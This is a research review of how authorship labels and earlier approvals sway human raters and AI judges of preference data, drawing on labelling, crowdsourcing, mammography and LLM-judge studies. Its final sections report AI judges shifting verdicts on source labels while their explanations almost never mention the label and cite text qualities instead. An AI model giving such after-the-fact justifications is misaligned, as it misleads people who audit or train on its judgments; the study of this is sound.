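Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, avoided the problem by giving each person texts from only one kind of source. ChatGPT-4 and professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote short advertisements and campaign messages, separately or in combination, and 1,203 people rated ten texts each. Some raters learned how their texts had been produced, while others heard nothing about humans or AI.

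Learning that a human expert had written the texts raised satisfaction by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (p = .003) and the price people said they would pay by about 20%. Learning that ChatGPT had written them lowered satisfaction by 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant (p = .35), and barely changed the price. People who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's texts, by 5.29 to 4.93, and the labels narrowed that lead but didn't reverse it.

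The satisfaction scores are weaker evidence than the title suggests. The p-value for the AI texts implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so the data would also fit an AI penalty as large as the human bonus. The prices support the claim better, because the estimated effect of the AI label on them is close to zero. One comparison did show an AI penalty, with people finding ChatGPT's campaign messages less convincing when they knew the source (4.88 against 5.07, p = .03).

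It is also unclear whether people were favouring humans or experts. To check, Zhang and Gosline told a third group that the texts might come from top professionals, from ChatGPT or from both together, without saying which. This didn't raise the ratings, and they conclude that people weren't responding to the professionals' prestige. But this group didn't know whether a professional had written the text they were rating, so the result doesn't rule out higher ratings when people are told that an expert wrote it.

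Nahar and colleagues' results also look like favouritism, and they don't depend on expertise. The plain label "written by human" raised both ratings of fallacious comments and trust in the commenter, while the AI label left both close to their unlabelled levels. Other experiments point instead to a penalty for AI text. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that readers gave essays and stories generated with ChatGPT lower marks for everything from grammar to originality when they knew about ChatGPT's role. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found a penalty of 2.66 percentage points, less than a third of the effect of labelling a headline false. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, the penalty was too small to distinguish from zero on any of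 five measures, although each group had more than 380 people.

Some of this disagreement may come from what readers assume when there is no label. If they assume a human wrote the text, only an AI label can change their rating. If they suspect a machine, the reverse is true. In the persuasion experiment described next, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Ratings of unlabelled text therefore reflect a mix of assumptions, which probably changes with the subject, the style and the year.

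### Weak and null results

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether authorship labels affect people's beliefs. GPT-4o wrote short messages on four policy questions that few people feel strongly about, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers showed the messages to 1,601 Americans, telling some that a policy expert wrote the message, telling others that an expert AI model did, and giving the rest no label. Agreement with the policy position rose by 10.7 points out of 100 with the human label, 9.4 with the AI label and 9.4 with no label.

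None of these differences was significant. The human label's estimated advantage over no label was 1.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.0), which rules out a large effect but not a small one. About nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. Ratings of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly either. However, every message cited outside sources, such as a study or survey, and quoted a named expert, which gave readers other reasons to trust it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a study of misinformation about trickle-down economics, also found that a misleading text influenced people regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

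*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (Rae, 2024) reports a null result that bears more directly on raters, because people had to choose between labelled texts. Each of 1,641 people read three human-written texts of the same kind, such as news stories, jokes, health articles or museum descriptions. One had an ordinary byline, one had a byline "with AI assistance" and one was labelled AI-generated. People were slightly more satisfied with the text with the ordinary byline (3.36 out of 5, against 3.27 for the one labelled AI-generated) and thought its author was better qualified. But the labels didn't significantly affect their ratings of originality, presentation or trustworthiness. The labels also made no significant difference when people chose between the three texts, and almost nobody mentioned the author as a reason for their choice.

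There is more evidence on creative writing, but it is less settled than its size suggests. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated stories and poems lower when they believed an AI had written or helped write them. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. An early version of the project, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found a penalty for emotional poems but no meaningful effect for short stories. The later experiments found a penalty for stories too.

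The comparison was with work attributed to a human, so the "penalty" could equally be a bonus for human authors. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) included unlabelled stories and found no reliable effect of the labels on enjoyment, creativity, originality or willingness to recommend. The labels did change how long people thought the stories had taken to write. They guessed about two and a half hours for a human-labelled story, far longer than for an AI-labelled one.

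Relationship advice is closer to what people ask of chatbots. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) labelled advice from people and GPT-4 as human, as AI, or not at all. In their first experiment, the label had no significant effect on ratings of quality. In the second, which used more prominent labels, advice labelled as human scored higher, with a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.26. In both experiments, the real source mattered more than the label, and people preferred GPT-4's advice.

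Research on journalism is just as mixed. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviews 47 studies, 28 of which reported whether attributing news to AI changed its credibility. Most of those 28 found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances, while smaller groups found that it raised or lowered credibility.

### Does outcome, task or wording explain the differences?

The table compares the main experiments on what people judged and whether each person saw both kinds of label.

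| Study | What people judged | Saw both labels? | Effect of a human label compared with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Which text is better | Yes | Large |
| Haverals and Martin | Which text fits a style better | Yes | Moderate |
| Rae | Three texts, rated and then compared | Yes | Small on satisfaction, none on choices |
| Nahar and colleagues | Logic of a comment | No | Large for fallacies, none for sound comments |
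| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of advice | No | Small |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Their own opinion of a policy | No | None detected |

What the studies measured partly explains the pattern in their results. The results on effort and qualifications suggest that authorship labels affect opinions of an author more reliably than opinions of the text. They may have the least effect on people's own policy views. But preference labels are judgments of texts, and the studies disagree most about how authorship labels affect those judgments.

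A rough calculation suggests that forced choices don't exaggerate the effect, even though a slight leaning is enough to decide between two similar texts. If ratings follow a bell curve, a standardised difference of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen rating given under the human label will be higher than one given under the AI label about 57% of the time. In Haverals and Martin's forced-choice experiment, the text with the human label was also chosen about 57% of the time, averaged over true and swapped labels. The forced-choice format alone therefore can't account for the two-thirds that Zhu and colleagues found.

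The type of task explains even less. Zhu and colleagues found similar effects for encyclopaedia entries, news summaries and persuasive writing. Rae's results didn't differ significantly between jokes and health articles. Raj and colleagues, in one experiment, asked some people to judge a story's artistry and others to judge its objective quality, and the penalty was about the same in both groups.

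Labels that claimed more expertise didn't show larger effects either. The two largest effects came from labels that claimed none. Gallegos and colleagues called both sources experts, which may have prevented a penalty for the AI label, but the human expert label still had no clear advantage over no label.

There is better evidence that the label's effect depends on how noticeable it is. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the researchers excluded the 31% of people who couldn't recall what they had been told about the author. In the second, they repeated the label on every page beside an icon of a person or a robot. Fewer people failed the recall check, and the effect on quality ratings became significant. However, the first experiment's results pointed in the same direction, so the difference between the two may be partly chance. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, people certainly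 noticed the labels, but the effect was still close to zero.

Labels may also have more effect when people can compare them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles and found that calling one AI-written lowered trust only if people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This would help explain the large effects when the two labels appear side by side. But Rae's participants saw all the labels together and mostly ignored them, and Nahar and colleagues found a large effect when each person saw only one label.

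A more promising explanation is that labels matter more when people have little else to judge by. Zhu and colleagues' workers were choosing between texts that were almost evenly matched without labels. Nahar and colleagues' readers were looking for fallacies, on which even expert annotators often disagree. Rae's participants, by contrast, had personal reasons for their judgments, such as a history of anxiety that made one health article more relevant. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that people rely on cues when the content is hard to judge. It also suggests that labels would matter most for close comparisons and difficult answers, where developers most need a human opinion.

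### When a human and an AI share the work

Many answers in preference data are the work of both a human and an AI, and labels that describe this have inconsistent effects on people. Nahar and colleagues found that fallacious comments seemed about as logical when labeled "human with AI assistance" (3.37) as when labeled "human" (3.35), while the label "AI with human assistance" had little effect (2.59). Readers took "human with AI assistance" to mean that a machine had polished a person's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined a machine's. In Raj and colleagues' study, however, readers marked down creative writing about as much for AI assistance as for full AI authorship.

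The reviewer's badge on the rental-deposit answer resembles "AI with human assistance", because the ideas would be the machine's and the human would only have checked them. One of Zhang and Gosline's conditions is an even closer match: human experts received ChatGPT's draft, could edit it freely, and had the final say. Telling readers this changed their satisfaction by −0.004 on the seven-point scale. The higher ratings for text labeled as human-written may therefore not extend to text that a human has merely approved.

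## What an earlier human approval does to ratings

Nobody seems to have tested how seeing an approval cue affects the preference labels people give. In the nearest design, from *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), AI models compare two texts after reading that 80% of readers preferred one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) covers human raters but claims only that bias from their working conditions is "plausible and testable". The evidence on people comes from other jobs, in which they could see that somebody had already made a decision.

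### Votes from earlier raters

The closest of these jobs is judging search results. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, paid Mechanical Turk workers three cents a time to read a topic description and a document and mark the document as relevant or not. Eickhoff checked their answers against earlier judgments of the same documents by experts at NIST, the US standards agency. In a plain version of the task, workers matched the experts about 80% of the time. In another version, each of the two options showed how many earlier workers had chosen it.

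Eickhoff first made up the tallies, telling workers that anywhere from none to all of ten earlier workers had found the document relevant. The higher the number, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was. Low numbers made them call it relevant less often, though this effect was somewhat weaker, and an even or nearly even split made little difference.

Showing workers how others had actually voted also lowered their accuracy, from 80% to 76%, apparently because they followed early mistakes. In a larger test with 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, accuracy was 69% with the votes displayed and 79% without them. Accuracy was lower with the votes in all nine sets of documents, significantly in six, and in the worst case fell from 82% to 60%. Eickhoff doesn't explain why the drop was much bigger in the larger test, so the direction of the effect is better established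 than its size.

Visible votes also weaken the usual protection against mistakes, which is to ask several people. Suppose three raters are each right 80% of the time and judge independently. Their majority will be right about 90% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, that drops to 80%, even though the raters agree perfectly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the same concern about preference labels: conditions that raters share can make their judgments correlated, so that a dataset contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to.

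Eickhoff also trained two kinds of search-ranking model on the labels and scored them against the experts' judgments. Labels from workers who had seen votes produced a worse ranking in all six comparisons, five of them statistically significant. Trained on these labels, one of the two models did worse on every collection than a standard search formula that needs no training. A search ranker isn't a reward model, and less accurate labels would probably have harmed it whatever caused the errors. But researchers have rarely shown raters an approval cue and then measured the harm to a model trained on their labels, as Eickhoff did.

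Unpaid voters are also swayed, at least by approval. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. They chose the comments at random, so those that started with a fake up-vote were, on average, no better than the rest. These comments still ended up with scores 25% higher, according to Taylor's (2013) short summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. A fake down-vote had no lasting effect on average, because some users added down-votes and others countered with up-votes.

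The fake votes worked at least partly by changing voters' opinions. Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. More people voted on the manipulated comments, but the mix of voters was not noticeably different, and the share of up-votes changed within groups of similar users.

This evidence applies almost directly to preference datasets built from forum votes, such as Stanford Human Preferences, because their labels come from the final scores. If one of two equally good answers happens to get an early up-vote, the dataset may well record it as the better one. The result is harder to apply to paid raters, because they have to choose an answer, while a forum user can skip a comment. It is also unclear which half of the finding would apply to them, since approving one answer in a pair amounts to rejecting the other.

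### A second reader who can see the first decision

The largest study of how a visible earlier decision affects a later one comes from breast-cancer screening, where the work resembles the review stage of an annotation project. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, which is called arbitration. The software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared readings with and without this blinding, using records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres from the CO-OPS trial. The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women.

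| Outcome | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, when the first recalled (first screens) | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls, when the first did not (first screens) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Women with cancer detected after arbitration | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who proved to have cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

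Second readers of mammograms who could see that the first reader had decided to recall a patient agreed with that decision about five percentage points more often than those who could not. In log-odds, the scale used for cue weight, the shift is about 0.24. An approval badge with the same weight would raise an answer's chance of winning against an equally good rival from 50% to 56%. The effect is modest compared with some effects of authorship labels on Mechanical Turk workers, but these readers were specialists who each examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

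Centres chose whether to blind their second readers, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A general tendency to recall more women at the unblinded centres probably does not explain the result, because the second row of the table shows that second readers there did not recall more of the women whom the first reader had cleared. This makes it more likely that they were responding to the first reader's decision.

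Second readers may have had good reason to respond to a first reader's recall, since a closer look could reveal a tumour they would otherwise have missed. Cooper and colleagues didn't record how readers used the first opinion, but the results suggest that few of the extra women recalled had cancer. Second readers who could see the first decision detected cancer in 0.83% of women, compared with 0.84% for blinded readers, and a smaller share of the women they recalled had cancer (16.0% against 17.8%).

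The effects on the screening programme as a whole are less certain. In Cooper and colleagues' headline result, which is for 60-year-old women at their first screen, blinding was associated with about 8% lower odds of recall (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986). For a woman of average age who had been screened before, as most had, the odds ratio was 0.869 (0.826 to 0.913). The odds ratio for cancer detection, 1.029 (0.970 to 1.089), is consistent with blinding helping, having no effect or doing slight harm. The higher proportion of recalled women who had cancer is statistically significant (p < .001), but blinding may not have caused it.

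The reason for doubt is that first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%). That gap of 0.26 percentage points is more than half the 0.45-point gap for second readers. The centres that blinded may have had better readers or different patients. First readers may also behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision. When Cooper and colleagues looked only at the six centres that used both methods, they found a similar reduction in recalls (odds ratio 0.883).

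The harm from following the first reader also depends on what happens to disagreements. In the English system, a disagreement brings in another opinion, so a second reader who goes along with a mistaken recall prevents the review that might have caught it. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with a Dutch study in which either reader could have a woman recalled. There, blinding raised the share of cancers detected by screening from 76% to 83%, but also produced more false alarms. Annotation projects that send only disputed labels to a senior reviewer resemble the English system, because a rater who copies an earlier choice keeps the label from reaching that reviewer.

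A smaller Scottish study, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023), suggests that second readers are influenced by whose decision they can see. The study covered 83,265 examinations by 11 readers. The second reader began blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones.

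Experienced readers are presumably right more often, which could produce agreement without any deference. But accuracy alone should make agreement rise with either reader's experience, and agreement fell as the second reader's experience rose. Experienced second readers may have trusted their own judgment more, or seen things their colleagues missed. De Vries and colleagues couldn't tell which readers had looked at the first opinion, and they found no link between agreement and cancer detection.

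### When a doctor has checked the chatbot's advice

In the screening studies, a human approved or rejected a picture. When an AI answer carries a human-approval badge, the rater also knows or suspects that a machine wrote the text. The approval might lead raters to give the answer some of the credit that people give human authors, or it might not change their view of machine-written text.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) tested this with 2,280 people across two experiments. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked about a topic such as giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy. Everyone read the same replies, which ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had edited. One group was told that the replies came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI, and a third that they came from both. In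 the second experiment, the third group was told that a doctor reviewed the AI chatbot's answers and could revise them.

In the first experiment, people rated the "human + AI" advice as less reliable (Cohen's *d* = 0.29) and less empathetic (*d* = 0.26) than the "human" advice. These gaps were almost as large as those between "human" and "AI", so a doctor's involvement barely improved ratings of the AI advice. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice labeled as coming wholly or partly from AI. The labels did not affect how easy the advice seemed to understand. They also did not significantly change how many people saved a link to the supposed service, although the share was highest for the doctor-reviewed chatbot (22.9%, against 19.3% for the doctor alone).

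Raters who provide preference labels usually know that a machine wrote both answers, so the useful comparison is between the "AI" and "human + AI" groups. The first experiment had 350 people per group, which gives that comparison a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a small benefit from approval, but probably not one as large as the benefit of human authorship. Zhang and Gosline's near-zero result for experts who revised ChatGPT's drafts and the weak effect of Nahar and colleagues' "AI with human assistance" label also suggest that any benefit is small.

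The experiments may have missed an effect for two reasons. Each person saw only one kind of label, whereas a badge would appear on one answer and not the other. The label's wording may also have been too weak, since "Reviewed by a doctor, who may revise it" doesn't make clear how closely the doctor looked. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human-AI combination more after being assured that humans would stay in charge of the decision. Nobody seems to have tested a much stronger endorsement, such as "A doctor read this answer and chose it over the alternative."

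That difference may also explain why approval had so little effect here, while other people's votes swayed workers. Eickhoff's tallies showed how others had answered the worker's own question, whether the document was relevant. A first reader's recall does the same for the second reader. The "human + AI" label described how the text was produced, and participants still had to work out what that implied about its quality. If this explanation is right, telling raters that the previous rater picked answer B should sway them more than a general "approved by a reviewer" badge.

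### Deference, anchoring and saved effort

A rater who agrees with an earlier choice may be deferring to the person who made it, but two other causes would produce the same label. One is anchoring, the tendency of judgments to drift towards a value that people have already seen, whatever its source. The other is saved effort, since accepting a choice is often less work than changing it. Only deference depends on a human having made the choice, so only deference would disappear if the interface kept the earlier choice but attributed it to chance.

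Anchoring can have a strong effect even when nobody has endorsed an answer. In another of Eickhoff's experiments, workers first judged a document's relevance from only its age, its length and a meaningless random number. They then saw the title and text and could change their answer. The first answers were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, but many workers kept them. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. In the larger test, this procedure did more damage than showing workers other people's votes.

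People don't always cling to a first judgment, though. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no evidence that reviewers of a scientific paper stay too close to their initial view after seeing a corrected, stronger result. The scores varied more than the researchers had planned for, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also left out the social side of reviewing, such as how reviewers interact with one another.

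Trained annotators also anchor on labels of unknown origin. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five MIT students with months of practice check the grammatical analysis of 360 sentences. Each analysis came from either a person or one of two computer programs, and the students didn't know which. They had to remove a mark from each word they approved, so they couldn't skip one by accident.

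The students still left many of the programs' choices in place. The two programs were about equally accurate when scored against the human-based version, but each made roughly a third fewer errors in sentence structure and half as many in parts of speech when scored against a version that began as its own output. Some of the choices the students left could have been legitimate alternatives, so a fifth annotator compared the versions without knowing their sources. The annotator preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of disagreements, and in at least 74% of cases where a student had approved a choice that only one program made. The students had evidently accepted analyses that they or their colleagues would have rejected in a fair comparison.

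Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, came closer to separating the effect of a suggestion from the effect of its source. They asked 410 online workers to tag themes in quotations from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccination in New York, with five workers tagging each quotation. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw a list headed "Suggested tags", some saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and some found the suggested tags already highlighted. GPT-4 produced these suggestions. The researchers also repeated the "Suggested tags" version with tags from Llama 3.1.

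The overlap between GPT-4's tags and the workers' majority choices was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Workers who saw a written list still had to select every tag themselves, so they weren't just leaving a default in place. Naming AI as the source made no notable difference to how helpful workers found the suggestions. Workers spent 54 seconds per quotation without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

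Some of this influence may have been useful. The workers had 20 tags to keep in mind, and a list could remind them of one they had overlooked. The tag for basing decisions on data appeared 4 times among the unaided majority choices and 19 times among those made with a written list. Like preference labeling, the task has no agreed right answers, so it is hard to know whether the unaided workers missed 15 real examples or the others accepted 15 poor ones.

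No group in the experiment believed that a person had chosen the tags, so the results show how strongly an anonymous suggestion can move labels, but not how much attributing it to a person would add. If most people already follow an unattributed suggestion, deference to a person may have little further effect.

Acceptance rates also can't show whether annotators are judging suggestions critically. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted about 70% of a model's suggestions, and the rate hardly changed between two rounds. The researchers took this as a sign that people remained critical, and accuracy was indeed higher with the suggestions. But a habit of agreeing could also produce a steady rate. Accuracy on cases where the suggestion is wrong is a better test. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when raters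 saw a model's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse on the cases the model had got wrong than they did unaided. Showing them two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. An explanation may therefore make a mistaken approval more persuasive.

People also disagree less often when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that every figure came from an AI, but had prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in some. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. The second group rejected fewer figures. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups saw the same mix of right and wrong figures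 from the same supposed source, so neither trust in the source nor anchoring explains the difference.

The extra work didn't make people less accurate. Those who had to enter corrections were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. That group accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This result doesn't carry over easily to preference labels. If reviewers accept more choices because rejecting them takes longer, the labels move towards the first rater's opinion, and reviewers correct less of any bias in it.

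Beliefs about the source also mattered. About half of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered questions about AI beforehand, and those who viewed it favourably missed more errors. Whether the first three suggestions were all wrong or all right made little difference to how participants judged the later ones. Chaiken's account of persuasion implies that raters should learn to ignore a careless reviewer, but these participants received no feedback, and three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. Every group received suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

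The best evidence of deference to people comes from studies in which the response depended on who had gone first. If second readers agreed with a recall only because seeing it on the screen anchored them or because agreeing took less work, it should not matter whether a novice or a veteran had entered it. Yet the Scottish readers agreed more with their more experienced colleagues. Herding on the news site also depended on whether the opinions came from friends or enemies. However, the source was not assigned at random in either comparison, and a colleague's experience is much more informative than an anonymous badge.

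## How AI raters respond to the same cues

Developers collect preference labels from language models as well as from people, because a model can compare far more pairs of outputs than a team of people could. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Justice or Prejudice?* that these judgments are used both to score models on benchmarks and as rewards in training.

An AI rater has no screen, so an endorsement cue reaches it as a sentence in the prompt, alongside the instructions, the question and the two answers. The test of pasting an answer into a blank document still separates cues from content. To measure "bandwagon" bias, Ye and colleagues tell the model that 90% of people believe one answer is better, which is an approval cue. Their test for "authority" bias adds a made-up citation to the answer itself, so the citation counts as content.

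AI raters don't get tired or hurry to earn more per hour, which removes two of the reasons people might rely on a cue. But they were trained on human writing and could have learned from it the rule that experts are usually right. The experiments below test authorship cues, not approval cues.

### Swapping one sentence in the prompt

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran a label-swap experiment on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. After each pair, they added a sentence attributing each text to a human author, a human expert, a large language model (LLM) or an unknown source. The model chose the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

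The verdict shift rate is defined as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but it is calculated as how much more often the model chooses the first text when that text has one label than when it has the other. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown", and 44% with the labels reversed, a shift of 18 points. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so more than 18% of verdicts may have changed.

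| Shift towards the first label, in points | GPT-4o, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the models rank sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. Every shift in the table is consistent with this order, but the evidence for parts of it is weak. The study never compared "expert" directly with "human", and it tested "expert" only with GPT-4o on factual answers. A 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts in 100. Even if only four verdicts flipped, all in the same direction, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation for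 the larger shifts on stories.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six models and more kinds of label. On stories, all six models favoured text labelled as human over text labelled as LLM. The shift was 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for both Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B, and 45 for Gemma 3 27B. On factual answers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3 shifted by only 6 or 7 points. The paper's 18-point result for GPT-4o with the "expert" label is the same as the earlier one and apparently comes from the same run, so it adds no support for that part of the order.

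Labels giving the author's gender are a useful control, and they shifted choices by up to about 6 points in no consistent direction. This means the models don't favour a text just because it comes with a sentence about its author. It also means that a 6-point shift towards "human" could be noise for any one model.

### A larger shift than in people

Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same style-matching task as their human participants. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version over Queneau's 49.4% of the time. True labels lowered this to 29.8%, and swapped labels raised it to 64.1%. The difference between the two labeled conditions was 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. This difference measures how much a text's share changes when it receives the human label, so it is also comparable with the verdict shifts above.

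All 13 models leaned towards the human label, each more strongly than people did on average. Averaging the ratings of several models would not remove this shared bias, because averaging only reduces errors that differ between raters.

In a second study, these models and GPT-4 each wrote their own versions of 30 styles, and each compared all 420 texts with Queneau's originals. Over 17,596 judgments, the gap between true and swapped labels was 25.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on something peculiar to GPT-4's writing. The gap ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across combinations of writer and rater, but each combination covered only 30 styles, so some of that spread is probably chance.

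One exercise in the first study was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether the rule was followed. Queneau's translator never used the letter, while GPT-4 used it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it was labeled as human, compared with 29% under its true label. People chose it less often under the human label (18%) than under the true one (39%). Each figure rests on fewer than 40 judgments. Language models handle individual letters poorly, so they may have had trouble checking the rule. If so, the result resembles the pattern in people, who seem to rely on labels more when the content is hard to judge.

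### Explanations that rarely mention the label

AI raters can easily give a reason for every choice, but those reasons may not reveal deference to a label. In the two-model experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, no explanation mentioned a label. The models instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. In the six-model experiment by the same group, the cue acknowledgment rate (the share of explanations that refer to the label) was at most 2% for every model when the labels were "human" and "LLM".

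These rates include explanations for the many verdicts that the label didn't change. On factual answers, perhaps only a few of GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the label, so few of its explanations needed to mention it. Gemma 3's result on stories is much more informative, because swapping the labels changed at least 45% of its verdicts, but only 1.5% of its explanations mentioned them.

Models sometimes mention the labels when explaining their choices. When the labels called the authors "educated" and "uneducated", Qwen3 mentioned them in 76% of its explanations for factual answers but only 13% of those for stories, even though the labels shifted its choices on stories by 74 points. How often a model mentions a cue on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do so on another.

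Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model had judged the same two texts, once with the true authorship labels and once with the labels swapped. The model's choice changed in 32.5% of these pairs, and its reasons usually changed too. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 cited Queneau's invented word "astrohelicoptering" as a strength when the text was labeled as human-written and as a distraction when it was labeled as AI-written. When both explanations discussed whether the texts followed a formal rule, the argument switched from favoring one text to favoring the other 30% of the time. When both discussed the texts' clarity, this happened 9% of the time.

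The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may be justifications rather than records of how the models reached their verdicts. A single explanation looks like a sensible argument about the text, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing it with the explanation the same model gives when the labels are swapped.

### Little effect on ratings of logic

Nahar and colleagues got a very different result with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models received the same news comments as the human raters, one at a time, and rated the logic of each on the same five-point scale. The prompt attributed all the comments to a human, an AI or some combination of the two, or gave no source.

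The human label had cut the gap between people's ratings of sound and fallacious comments by about two-thirds. It hardly changed the gap in the models' ratings, which went from 0.80 to 0.67 points for GPT-5.2, from 1.34 to 1.26 for Gemini and from 0.74 to 0.78 for Claude. No model's ratings differed significantly between any two labels. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic made them stricter but left them similarly insensitive to the labels.

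The labels may still have a small effect. Nahar and colleagues tested three models with three kinds of prompt on both sound and fallacious comments. In all 18 combinations, ratings were 0.04 to 0.33 points higher under the human label than under the AI label. The combinations reuse the same comments, so the 18 results aren't independent. But in the main analysis, the label had a significant overall effect on the models' ratings, although no single comparison between labels was significant after statistical correction.

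This effect looks more like a penalty for AI than a bonus for humans. With the basic prompt, ratings under the human label stayed within 0.1 points of those with no label. The AI label lowered ratings of sound comments by 0.2 to 0.3 points and ratings of fallacious comments by 0.15 points or less. People showed almost the reverse pattern, which, if real, means that the labels lead people to overrate fallacious comments labeled as human and AI raters to underrate sound comments labeled as AI.

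### Model, wording, task or format?

A difference between older and newer models can't fully explain the conflict, because results for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone varied across three of these studies. Its ratings of stories shifted by 22 points in the two-model experiment, and it was more affected than people were in Haverals and Martin's study, yet its ratings of logic hardly moved. Newer models may still be somewhat less susceptible. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest of Haverals and Martin's 13 models, showed the largest effect, but a single outlier isn't enough to establish a trend.

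There is little evidence on models released in 2026. Nahar and colleagues tested two of them, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and report that source labels had little effect on either. But their figures measure the models' confidence in their ratings, not the ratings themselves. Both models are also small, so they may not be representative of the models a leading developer would use as raters.

The wording of the labels matters little, at least for the contrast between human and AI. Haverals and Martin repeated their first study on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shift was about as large each time, so Queneau's reputation doesn't explain the models' results.

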